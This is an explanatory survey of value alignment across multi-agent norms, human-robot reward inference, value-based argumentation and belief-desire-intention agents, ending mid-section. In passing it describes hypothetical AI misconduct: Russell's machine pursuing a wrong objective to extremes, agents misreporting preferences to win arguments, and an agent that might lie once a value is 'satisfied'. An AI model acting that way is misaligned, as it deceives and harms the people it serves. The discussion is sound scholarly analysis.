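# Value alignment in normative multi-agent systems and human-robot interaction

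## What does "value alignment" mean in agent societies and in robotics?

Value alignment, broadly, is the problem of getting artificial agents to act in accordance with human values. Two research communities study narrower, technical versions of it. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs and sometimes people act in a shared environment, ask whether the rules of such a society promote values like equality. Researchers on human-robot interaction ask how a robot comes to act on the same objective as the person it works with. Research on the risks of very capable AI uses the term in yet another way.

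A tax code illustrates the problem in agent societies. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) simulate 200 software agents who pay tax into a common fund. The fund grows by 5% and is then returned to the agents in shares that depend on how rich each one is. Ten agents always try to evade the tax, and those who are caught pay it plus a fine. The designer can change the tax rates, the shares, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. To judge a combination of these settings, Montes and Sierra run the simulation and examine the final distribution of wealth. For equality, they use the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone equally rich) to 1, and for fairness, they count how many evaders end up in the poorest fifth.

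In the robotics example, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave each player of a video game 25 minutes to search 40 sites, 23 of which hid a threat. At every site, a robot adviser recommended for or against sending in an armoured vehicle first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, and going in without it cost 5 points of health if there was a threat inside. Some people would rather lose time and others would rather risk their health, so the robot has to learn which its partner prefers, whereas Montes and Sierra don't need to know what individual agents want.

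### Norms, values and what they apply to

In both literatures, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to pursue goals. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action. Some norms, called conventions, emerge without a central authority when a pattern of behaviour spreads through a population until it dominates. Others, such as tax codes, come from a designer or an authority. Montes and Sierra use the word "norm" only for these prescribed rules.

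Norms also differ in how they are enforced. A regimented norm is one that the environment makes impossible to break, such as a bidding deadline on an auction site that rejects late bids. Norms that agents can break need monitoring and perhaps sanctions. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case of a sanctioned norm, with the chance of detection set to 1. This seems not quite right, since an agent who is certain to be fined may still break the norm if the fine is small. The set of norms in force is the society's normative system. An institution is a normative system together with the body that issues and enforces it, such as a tax authority or the operator of an online market.

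*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) models the world as a set of states, with actions leading from one state to another. A norm removes some of these steps or changes where they lead. For example, with no tax, being paid adds a person's whole salary to their money, but under a 20% income tax it adds only 80% of it. One can then judge a norm by the states that agents reach under it.

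In both papers, Sierra and his co-authors base their account of values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They adopt only its claims that values are concepts or beliefs, hold across situations, refer to desirable goals or ways of behaving, and serve as standards for judging actions and outcomes. Schwartz also argues that values help people meet biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups alive, but Montes and Sierra do not use this part of the theory because evolutionary survival is not really a concern for software. Sierra and colleagues add that a society adopts a finite set of values and orders them by importance, which forms a value system. Individuals have their own value systems, which may differ from the society's.

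"Equality" in this general sense is too abstract to compute with. In tax policy it may mean redistribution, and at home an even split of the chores. Value grounding turns the abstract value into something measurable in one setting, such as the Gini index in the tax simulation. Sierra and colleagues ground values in properties of states. For example, someone who values equality between women and men will look at whether pay and parental leave are equal, but will not care whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. Montes and Sierra leave the choice of grounding entirely to the designer, and their agents do not learn it.

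### Reward functions, and how a robot infers one

Roboticists usually start from a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the decision-maker, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The reward function is the numerical objective that the robot maximises over the whole run.

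In the search mission, the state is the person's trust in the robot, and the robot's actions are its two possible recommendations. Trust rises or falls depending on whether the robot's advice serves the person well. The robot plans backwards from the last site so that it can account for how each recommendation affects later trust.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, whereas ordinarily a designer writes the reward function and the robot computes the behaviour. Stuart Russell (2017) describes the inferred function as a "succinct explanation" of what the observed agent is doing.

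The costs in the simulation by Bhat and colleagues are simple enough to follow this through by hand. Sending the vehicle costs 10 units of time, and meeting a threat without it costs 10 units of health. The person puts a weight w on health and 1 − w on time, so that

reward = −w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost).

Suppose the person is either careful (w = 0.7) or hurried (w = 0.3), and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. A drone scan of the next site gives a 0.9 chance of a threat. For the careful person, sending the vehicle has a penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and going in without it has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 10 × 0.9 = 6.3. For the hurried person, the two penalties are 7 and 2.7.

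People do not always take the better option, so Bhat and colleagues make the probability of a choice depend on how much better it is. The probability of sending the vehicle is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the expected reward for sending it minus the expected reward for not sending it. The careful person, deciding alone, sends it about 96% of the time (g = 3.3), and the hurried person about 1% of the time (g = −4.3).

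Now the robot advises against the vehicle and the person sends it anyway. By Bayes' rule, the robot's estimate of the probability that the person is the careful type rises from 50% to 0.964/(0.964 + 0.013), or about 99%. If the robot had recommended the vehicle and the person had complied, the robot would have learned much less, because the person might just have trusted the advice. In the model, a person with trust t follows the recommendation with probability t and otherwise decides alone. At t = 0.5, the careful type complies 98% of the time and the hurried type 51%, so compliance raises the estimate only from 50% to 66%.

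The actual robot assigns probabilities to all weights from 0 to 1 and uses the average as its estimate. The method assumes that people choose roughly in line with their own weights and care only about health and time. If a player sends the vehicle because it is fun to watch, the robot will wrongly judge them to be careful.

### Three meanings of one term

Work on agent societies treats alignment as a property of norms. Sierra and colleagues start with the broader question of whether agents' decisions agree with the values those agents hold, then argue that because norms govern behaviour, we should check the norms. Montes and Sierra give a practical reason to focus on norms. The host of a platform often did not write the programs that use it and cannot inspect them, but can set the rules. Under this definition, a society can count as aligned with equality even if none of its agents care about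 equality.

This approach takes the values and their grounding as given, along with a simulation good enough to show the norms' effects. It succeeds when it finds a normative system whose outcomes score as high as possible on the chosen value, averaged over many simulated runs. The result depends heavily on the grounding. In the tax example, a code that drives every evader into the poorest fifth scores perfectly on fairness. Someone who thinks fairness calls for a proportionate fine would disagree, and searching for better tax rates would not reveal the disagreement. Sierra and colleagues better accommodate such disagreement because they define a value through one agent's preferences between states, so the same norm can be aligned for one person and misaligned for another.

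In robotics, value alignment means reward alignment, a match between two parties' objectives. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as ensuring that the objectives of intelligent systems match those of their human users. Bhat and colleagues narrow it to goal alignment within a task. This work usually takes the person's objective as given and tries to match the robot's to it. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), also by Bhat and colleagues, notes that equal reward functions are enough for alignment when the robot and person choose among the same actions, but not when they do separate parts of a job.

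Bhat and colleagues found little earlier work testing whether matching a robot's values to a person's helps the team. In their experiment with 24 students, participants trusted a robot that adopted their weights more than one that kept its own, but the team's score did not improve significantly. They also point out that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task.

In the AI-risk sense, value alignment concerns keeping powerful systems pursuing the goals people intend. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project page *Value alignment problem* asks how increasingly autonomous and capable AI systems can have the goals needed for good outcomes from a human point of view. This sense assumes that the machine is competent. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell imagines a machine that pursues the wrong objective very effectively and tries to turn all the matter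 it can reach into paper clips. His talk slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, explain that if an objective leaves out something people value, the best plan for that objective often pushes the missing thing to an extreme. A successful system would make decisions that stay good for people however capable it became. This does not require one official list of values. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes Russell as saying that nobody he knows of in the field believes in a single universal set.

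In the search mission, a small error in alignment can be harmless. For a robot that looks at one site at a time, sending the vehicle is the better choice whenever w is greater than 1/(1 + p), where p is the chance of a threat. This threshold is about 0.53 when p is 0.9 and about 0.91 when p is 0.1, so a robot that estimated a person's weight at 0.6 when it was really 0.9 would give the right advice at both kinds of site. A rough estimate is enough when there are only two actions and two things to care about. Russell's concern in the Edge essay is with systems that have far more options, and he writes that researchers do not yet understand how much the danger from small errors in alignment grows as decision-making improves.

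He treats household robots as part of the same subject, though. In the same essay, a robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot learns to help serve the owner's values without coming to want coffee itself.

### How the term reached both fields

Research on norms for artificial agents predates the term "value alignment" and began with traffic problems. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a building full of mobile robots, each with its own programmer. Having one person program all the robots was unrealistic, and negotiating every encounter could overwhelm them. A social law set in advance, such as "keep to the right", prevents head-on collisions but takes away some of each programmer's freedom.

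They worked this out on an n × n grid. Their simplest law sends every robot along one winding route through all the cells. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a nearby cell, which takes on the order of n² steps. If robots can see one cell around them, a better law sets one-way lanes on a coarser grid, with first come, first served at the junctions, and lets robots plan paths close to the shortest ones. The researchers judged a law by coordination, meaning that robots avoid collisions and deadlocks and all reach their destinations.

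By 2005 the subject had its own symposium, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), at the convention of AISB, the British society for AI. According to Montes and Sierra, the use of prescriptive norms to carry moral values is much more recent, and the closest earlier work they cite dates from 2018 and 2020. Researchers still chose rules for their effects, as in the robot grid, but they wanted different effects.

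The phrase "value alignment" came from the debate on AI risk. The forum post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it to a November 2014 piece by Russell, and his *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) is dated 14 November. It is less clear whether he coined it. In another forum thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor recalls Russell suggesting "alignment" that year to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group working on AI risk. Another contributor asked Russell at an event and reports that he denied having named the problem. Arbital's *AI alignment* nevertheless credits him with "value alignment problem". MIRI dropped "value" so that people would not mistake learning human values for the whole problem.

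Robotics researchers kept the term "value alignment". Russell had already listed inverse reinforcement learning under that heading in his slides, noting that even machines well short of human intelligence need it if they work among people. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast the problem as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a person who knows the objective and a robot that does not. A year later, Fisac and colleagues built on that game and presented value alignment as a key to designing robots that fit into human workflows.

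McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that publication picked up around 2015. Their sample covers only English-language computer science papers from one database, up to November 2023. They suspect that the 2016 paper led some researchers to equate value alignment with matching objective functions. They also find that a definition from the norms literature, based on preferences among norms, differs greatly from the others. Some papers never define the term. McKinlay and colleagues propose defining it as an ongoing process in which people and agents express abstract values and put them into practice in particular settings. This definition is broad enough to cover both tax codes and search robots, but it includes no measure of success for either.

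## How can an agent argue about actions when people rank values differently?

According to Sierra and colleagues, the same norm can be aligned with one person's values and misaligned with another's. Their method does not specify how two such people could settle what to do, but value-based argumentation models this. An agent lists the arguments for and against an action, attaches to each the value it promotes, and works out which arguments are acceptable under a particular ranking of the values.

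The idea comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people who disagree about a decision differ over which rule applies, how to read the facts or which ends matter, and have not made an error of logic. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives the example of a dispute about taxes, in which one side wants to raise them for the sake of equality and the other to lower them for the sake of enterprise. Both sides accept that the policies would have these effects and value both equality and enterprise, so they disagree only about which is more important.

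### Arguments, attacks and audiences

Bench-Capon built on an abstract model that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung ignored the content of arguments and recorded only which arguments attack which, so the model can be drawn as dots joined by arrows. In this model, a reasonable person accepts an argument only if they can answer every attack on it with another argument they accept.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. A conflict-free set is admissible if, whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. It represents a position that someone could hold consistently and defend against every attack in the model.

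The tax dispute has two preferred extensions. "Raise taxes" and "lower taxes" attack each other, so each is defensible on its own, and Dung's model gives no basis for choosing between them.

Bench-Capon adds to Dung's model a set of values, a function that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences. An audience is a person or group identified by how they rank the values. For an audience, argument x defeats argument y if x attacks y and the audience does not prefer y's value to x's. An attack therefore succeeds when both arguments promote the same value. Deleting the attacks that do not defeat their target leaves an ordinary Dung model for that audience. If the audience ranks equality first, the attack from "lower taxes" on "raise taxes" is deleted, and only "raise taxes" survives.

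An audience that ranks all the values gets exactly one preferred extension, provided that no loop of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value. Any other loop contains at least two values, so somewhere along it an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the loop. With the failed attacks removed, the extension can be found by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting the arguments they attack, and repeating with what remains. Bench-Capon thinks a loop within one value is a sign of flawed reasoning, which people should sort out before they present the arguments.

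This works only if the ranking is complete. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) defines an audience more loosely, as a partial ordering that may leave some values unranked, and calls it "specific" only if it ranks them all. If an audience has no preference between equality and enterprise, both tax policies remain defensible, as they do in Dung's framework.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if at least one does, and indefensible if none does. Objectively acceptable arguments are useful for persuasion because nobody can reject them by ranking the values differently.

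### The insulin case

Bench-Capon applies the model to a case that the legal theorists Coleman and Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma he enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic and is out, and uses some of hers. The question is whether he was justified and whether he owes her anything. There are four arguments:

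- A: Hal may take the insulin, because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life. (Value: life.)
- B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. B attacks A. (Value: property.)
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B. (Value: property.)
- D: If Hal were too poor to compensate her, he should still be able to take the insulin, because nobody should die of poverty. D attacks C. (Value: life.)

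Coleman's position uses only arguments A, B and C. Every audience then accepts A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. Christie adds argument D, which holds that if Hal would not have to pay if he were poor, he should not have to pay if he is rich either.

Suppose the audience ranks life above property. B's attack on A fails, so A stands. Nothing attacks D, and D defeats C, the only argument against B, so B stands too. The audience therefore accepts A, B and D. It can consistently accept both A and B because it agrees that Hal infringed Carla's rights but holds that his life mattered more.

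If the audience ranks property above life, D's attack on C fails. C defeats B because they share a value, so nothing defeats A. This audience accepts A, C and D, so Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Both audiences accept A, which makes it objectively acceptable, and they can agree that Hal was justified even while they disagree about compensation.

Without values, the model gives a worse answer. D defeats C, the only argument that attacks B, so B survives and defeats A. Adding an argument in Hal's favour therefore makes his action unjustifiable.

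Ranking life first does not always help Hal, though. Bench-Capon adds an argument F, that Hal is endangering Carla's life, which attacks A and promotes life. C attacks F, because Carla is in no danger if she is properly compensated. An audience that puts life first must reject A, because F defeats A and C is too weak to defeat F. Only an audience that puts property first accepts A, so Hal may save his life only if life is the less important value, which is not what his defenders intended.

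Bench-Capon resolves this by appealing to fact. If Carla has plenty of insulin at home, F fails however an audience ranks life and property. He treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, arguing that rejecting facts is wishful thinking. If nobody knows how much insulin Carla has, the two factual claims attack each other, and an audience that ranks life above property can reach either verdict on A. Anyone trying to persuade that audience has to settle the fact first.

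### Where the arguments come from

Bench-Capon wrote these arguments by hand. He and Katie Atkinson then developed the practical reasoning scheme, a template for generating arguments about action. Its arguments take the form "In the current circumstances, I should perform this action, to bring about a new situation, which achieves a goal and so promotes a value." *States, goals and values* (2016), which revisits the scheme, gives the example of a thirsty person in a bar on a hot day. Drinking a lager will quench the person's thirst (the goal) and so make them happier (the value). The scheme separates goal and value because an objector may accept that the lager would quench the thirst but deny that it would make the drinker happier. A negative version of the scheme covers actions, like Hal's, that prevent harm to a value.

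The scheme comes with seventeen critical questions, each a way to attack an argument built from it. Eight concern how the problem is set up, such as whether the action would have the stated consequences and whether the value is legitimate. Two concern the agent's uncertainty about whether the circumstances are as it believes and whether the other agents will do their part. The remaining seven concern the choice of action, such as whether another action would achieve the same goal and whether this one has a side effect that damages some other value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, treat these groups as successive stages, in which the agent first models the problem, then resolves its uncertainty, and then chooses an action.

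They model the problem as a transition system, the same kind of map of states and actions that Sierra and colleagues use. Here each step results from a joint action, one action by every agent at the same time, because what an agent achieves often depends on what others do. Each step has a label for each value, showing whether the step promotes the value, demotes it or has no effect on it. The labels go on steps rather than states because reaching a state where you have $100 promotes wealth only if you had less before. The agent can use these labels to construct arguments. It has an argument for an action if a step that includes the action promotes a value, and an objection if the same step demotes another value.

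Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, rebuild the insulin case this way. They describe each person by whether they have insulin, have money and are alive. The values are life and freedom, where a person loses freedom by running out of money, and they count Hal's life and Carla's life as separate values. They also assume that everyone ranks a person's life above the same person's freedom. The scheme and its critical questions yield 13 arguments, and the verdict depends on who has money:

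| Who has money | Hal should take the insulin if the audience ranks | Hal should compensate Carla if the audience ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hal's life above Carla's life | Never, since he cannot |
| Only Carla | Hal's life above Carla's freedom | Never, since he cannot |
| Only Hal | Hal's life above Carla's freedom | Carla's life above Hal's freedom |
| Both | Hal's life above Carla's freedom | Carla's freedom above Hal's freedom |

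In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's account, the moral ranking treats both people equally and puts life above freedom. Under this ranking, Hal should take the insulin unless neither of them has money, and he must pay only if he has money and Carla has none. But Hal doesn't know Carla's finances. If he has money, he should pay, because paying is required in one of the two possible situations and acceptable in the other. If he has none, taking the insulin may kill Carla, while leaving it may cause him to die needlessly. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it in this case morally excusable, though not morally correct.

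The scheme can also leave agents stuck. In *States, goals and values*, two trains on separate tracks share a tunnel, and each ranks safety above progress. When both wait at the entrance, each has a good argument for staying there, so neither ever moves. The 2016 version lets each agent have its own rules for what promotes a value. If the eastbound train counts movement as progress only when the tunnel is certainly clear, it has no argument for entering while the westbound train is waiting. If the westbound train knows this, it can safely go.

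The original scheme also covers only one step ahead, so it cannot justify an action taken to make something possible later. *Taking the Long View*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, adds arguments about longer-term effects. Earlier models also relied on assumptions about what other agents believe and prefer. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, also by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, offers a method that uses only the reasoning agent's own beliefs and preferences.

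### Deciding when to break a norm

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, use this method to argue that agents should sometimes break norms. Regimentation works in a limited and predictable environment, but a driverless car operates on open roads, where its designers cannot foresee every situation. They also cite the view that a rule nobody can break isn't really a norm, since it resembles a rule of a game, where the only alternative to compliance is not to play. Explicit rules and penalties leave an agent free to disobey but give it no way to tell when it should.

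One proposal is for the agent to reason about the values that a norm serves. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a driverless car at a red light, and the car can make room only by rolling over the stop line. The rule against crossing the line protects safety. Creeping forward a metre would help protect the patient's life and reduce safety slightly. Driving straight across the junction would reduce safety much more without helping the patient any further. The agent can use the proposed scheme to compare these actions and decide whether and how to break the rule.

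Bench-Capon and Modgil also argue for grounding norms in values rather than in what purely self-interested players would settle on, because people in experiments don't behave like such players. A survey of 131 dictator games, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another, did not match the standard prediction. Neither did a survey of 37 papers on ultimatum games, in which the other player can refuse the split, or a study of fifteen societies.

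They expect a full model to need logics of obligation and of agents' beliefs, desires and intentions as well as value-based reasoning. They also require that an agent have an acceptable set of values in an acceptable order. This requirement matters because an agent with a bad ranking could produce a well-formed argument for breaking almost any rule. Anyone can check whether a car crossed a stop line, but checking whether it crossed for a good reason means examining its ranking of values, its model of the situation and its estimate of the consequences.

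### The cost of considering every audience

If the audience is known and no loop of attacks stays within a single value, finding the accepted arguments takes time proportional to the number of attacks. Showing that an argument is objectively acceptable, meaning that every audience would accept it, is harder. A set of n values has n! strict rankings, and in the worst case one has to try them all.

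It is easy to decide whether a given audience accepts an argument, but Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* that deciding whether at least one audience accepts it is NP-complete, so no known method always finds such an audience quickly. Deciding whether every audience accepts the argument is coNP-complete, which means that finding a ranking that rejects it is equally hard. According to Dunne (2010), in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, these problems stay this hard even under severe restrictions on the pattern of attacks. Finding an accepting audience is hard even when the attacks form a binary tree, a shape that makes many other problems easy.

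Bench-Capon replies that real disputes involve few values, often only two, and that one can stop following a chain of attacks as soon as a value repeats. This is convincing for two values, which have 2 rankings, and even for ten, which have about 3.6 million, each quick to process. It is less convincing when each person's life and freedom count as separate values, as in the second version of the insulin case, because ten people would then have 20 values, with about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings.

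### Objections about values and rankings

Each argument in the 2003 model promotes exactly one value, but actions often serve several. If Hal takes the insulin and pays, he protects both Carla's life and her freedom. Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave that argument both values and let it defeat an argument that promotes only Carla's life, because the first argument's values include the second's. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, instead combine the arguments for an action. Both approaches help with actions that have several benefits, but a ranking alone is not enough to determine when several lesser values together outweigh a greater one.

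A ranking of values also doesn't account for how much of each value is at stake. If life ranks above property, avoiding a tiny risk to someone's life takes priority over saving any number of houses. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) applies a value-based framework to a dispute between a bank and a customer over unauthorised payments. It ranks the values by what courts usually prioritise, which puts customer protection first, and the customer's arguments win. According to the paper, one can see which party will win before considering all the arguments. That makes the decision easy to explain, but it also means evidence of the customer's negligence, which the bank raises under the value of due diligence, cannot change the result.

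*States, goals and values* offers a partial solution by letting a value stop counting above a threshold. In its example, a worker earns 10 an hour and already works eight hours a day. If the worker wants at least 80 a day and doesn't care about earning more, a ninth hour does not promote money, so even a worker who ranks money above leisure has no reason to work it. The paper also considers loss aversion, under which agents put avoiding a loss ahead of making a gain and use the ranking of values only to break ties. Thresholds take amounts into account without putting every value on one numerical scale, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

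People who agree on a ranking may still disagree about what promotes a value. Mary and Jane both value happiness, and each has the chance of a better job in Australia, away from her partner in Britain. Jane thinks success will make her happy, so she labels the move as promoting happiness. Mary thinks separation will make her unhappy, so she labels it as demoting happiness. The 2016 version writes these labels as explicit rules, which Mary and Jane can challenge. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) goes further and models arguments about whether accepting an argument promotes or demotes a value. Its logical language lets arguments support or attack other supports and attacks.

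People may also dispute the ranking itself. Sanjay Modgil's extended frameworks allow for this by letting an argument attack an attack. In the insulin case, someone could argue that life matters more than property because only the living can enjoy property. This argument attacks B's attack on A, so B no longer defeats A, and no separate ranking is needed. Someone who disagrees can attack the new argument like any other. *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, by Bench-Capon and Modgil, uses the same method for exceptions to norms. The method makes the reasons for a ranking explicit, but if the arguments about the ranking defeat one another, several positions are again defensible and nothing in the model determines which to choose.

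People can also misreport what they value. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) builds on contractualism, the view that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. The paper acknowledges that the strength of arguments in its system depends directly on preferences that the agents set, so an agent could adjust its preferences to control which arguments win. Value-based frameworks have the same weakness when audiences declare their own rankings, since Hal could keep his money by claiming that he puts life first.

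### Using language models to build and judge arguments

Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute agree on what the arguments are and which ones attack which others. The practical reasoning scheme generates the arguments, but somebody still has to build the transition system by hand. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's first version of the insulin case, Hal could apparently buy insulin instead of taking Carla's, although the story rules out buying it. To block the spurious arguments when they built a simulation, they had to add a variable for whether insulin was on sale.

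Language models might take over some of this work. The system in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) uses one to extract arguments and their relations from the text of a debate, with degrees of uncertainty, and passes the result to a formal reasoner. The paper on the contractualist framework proposes that a language model supply only the arguments a scenario needs, because enumerating all of them can be computationally hard. The framework would still miss any value its designers left out, since it does not discover new ones from the scenario.

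Automating the critical questions requires a model to recognise what kind of argument it has been given. *ArgBench* (2026) tested three open models (Mistral-22b, Llama3.3-70b and Qwen3-32b) on classifying arguments by scheme, and they did poorly, scoring about 0.13 to 0.27 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Some of the failure may come from unfinished reasoning rather than poor recognition. Qwen3-32b did not finish its reasoning on 78% of the argument reasoning questions, and the long instructions may have made this worse. Stronger models may do better.

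Deciding which arguments win is a separate task. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested how well language models could rank the arguments in real debates without being told which attacked or supported which. It compared their rankings with those of a formal method that gives each argument a degree of strength. The models matched the formal method only partly, and the length of the debate and the order of the arguments strongly affected their performance. This favours leaving the evaluation to a formal procedure, at least for long debates. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) presents a method for debates in which a language model estimates how strong each argument is and how likely each candidate answer is, and a formal calculation combines the estimates. It consistently outperformed other methods that add argumentation to language models.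 But the strengths are the model's own estimates and do not depend on an audience's values, so the method has no obvious way to give two audiences different answers.

Critical questions can also be used to test a language model. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers have a model make a moral argument, identify the scheme it used, and ask it that scheme's critical questions. They score the answers and track whether the model's commitments stay stable. Because the questions depend on the model's argument, it has to answer objections to its own reasoning rather than a standard list. A model that defends its argument well may still rank values in a way its users would reject.

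Finding out how a model ranks values is itself difficult. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares debates written by AI with matched human ones, using Schwartz's ten basic values. The AI debates appealed to a broad range of values, but differed from the human ones in how much each passage concentrated on particular values and in how the emphasis changed from turn to turn. The range of values a model mentions is therefore weak evidence of which ones it would put first when they conflict.

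## How do agents with beliefs, desires and intentions use values to choose plans?

Value-based argumentation helps an agent make one decision at a time. A home robot that looks after an older person also has to notice changes through the day, drop goals that no longer make sense and finish what it starts. Many researchers build such agents on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. These agents can use values to choose between different ways of reaching a goal.

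### The cycle

The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who saw people as planning agents. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it has committed itself to doing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, describes how programming languages for agents turn these ideas into data structures. A typical agent repeats the following steps:

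1. It takes in new information from sensors or messages.
2. It updates its beliefs and makes sure that the new information does not contradict them.
3. It adopts goals.
4. It searches a library of ready-made plans for those that could achieve a goal. Each plan has a condition, such as good weather, that must hold before the agent can use it.
5. It picks one of these plans and commits to it. The plan is now an intention.
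6. It carries out the plan. Some steps are themselves goals, which send the agent back to the library. If a plan fails, the agent tries another.

Commitment separates intentions from desires. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that it is irrational to intend two things you know are incompatible, but not to desire them both. Someone may want to spend the same evening at home and at the theatre, but cannot sensibly plan to do both. Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, explains why commitment helps. Classical decision theory assumes an agent can weigh every alternative before acting, but the world keeps changing while a real agent thinks. Existing intentions narrow the search, so a robot that already intends to serve dinner only has to compare ways of serving it. Reconsidering takes a lot of work, because dropping one intention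 may mean revising the whole plan.

An agent can choose between plans without using values. Programmers often fix the choice in advance, by ranking the plans or building in a criterion such as speed. In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues argue that this works badly for an agent with many unrelated tasks, such as a companion robot. For example, health should affect both what a person eats and whether they walk or drive to the shop, but separate rules for the two choices would not connect them.

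### Choosing a meal

In their scenario, a robot chooses a meal for an older person. It can heat a frozen meal, which is the healthiest option, or make toast, which is cheap and sustainable but not nutritious. It can also get pizza from a local firm within walking distance, or from a multinational that is cheaper but less sustainable. The four values are desire, health, wealth and sustainability. "Desire" here means how much the user wants the food, not a desire in the BDI sense.

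Each value has a target and a current level of satisfaction, which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The programmer labels plans with their effects on these levels. For example, eating pizza lowers health by 5, and walking to the local firm raises it by 4. The robot can only walk in good weather, which has a 50% chance, so it averages the effects for good and bad weather. The average effect of local pizza is +20 on desire, −3 on health, −20 on wealth and +8.5 on sustainability.

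To compare meals, the agent works out how far each value would still be below its target afterwards. It squares each shortfall, multiplies it by the value's salience, a weight for how much the value matters to the goal at hand, and adds up the results. A value at or above its target adds nothing. The agent chooses the meal with the lowest total. Squaring makes a shortfall of 40 count four times as much as one of 20, so the most neglected values have the most influence on the choice.

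Cranefield and colleagues give an example in which every target is 100, all saliences are equal, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. After a frozen meal, health is 40 short, wealth 27 and sustainability 65, so the total is 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 = 6,554. The same sum for every meal gives:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
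|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal should win, but Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza. Rounding can't explain this. Desire is already above its target, so the pizza's advantage there does not count, and the frozen meal is better on the other three values. The pizza would therefore lose under any choice of saliences. Perhaps the program used different levels from the published ones. If desire were at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50, the local pizza would win with 5,951 against 6,225 for the frozen meal.

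They also report that the agent chooses the frozen meal when all four values are equally important, toast when wealth overrides everything else, and the multinational's pizza when wealth is somewhat more important than the rest and sustainability does not matter. They attribute the last choice to the pizza's lower cost, but that only explains why the agent prefers it to the local pizza. The frozen meal is even cheaper, so the user's desire for pizza must also have strongly influenced the choice.

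The agent cannot make these choices one at a time, because the choice of firm determines whether it can walk. Before acting, it therefore passes all the options to a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best combination, and follows the solver's recommendation. The solver took about 0.23 seconds on this problem, which had 194 variables and 370 constraints. If the recommended course fails, the agent returns to its ordinary way of choosing plans, so values may no longer guide the choice. Cranefield and colleagues tested only this scenario, without users, and leave larger problems and decisions by several agents to future work.

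### Values that fill up and run down

The idea of comparing a value's level with a target comes from earlier simulations by Gennaro Di Tosto and Frank Dignum. Their agents had internal needs, called drives, and used values to prioritize them. Treating values a little like hunger takes their levels into account, which ranking them does not. It also allows exceptions, such as eating cake on your birthday while trying to lose weight.

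This approach suits some values better than others. If the user's health is at 150 and the target is 100, the robot can serve toast five times before health affects its choices, ignoring the gradual decline over time. That may be acceptable for enjoyment or spending, but it is harder to accept for honesty, since an agent that had been truthful all week would be free to tell a few lies.

### Preferences over plans

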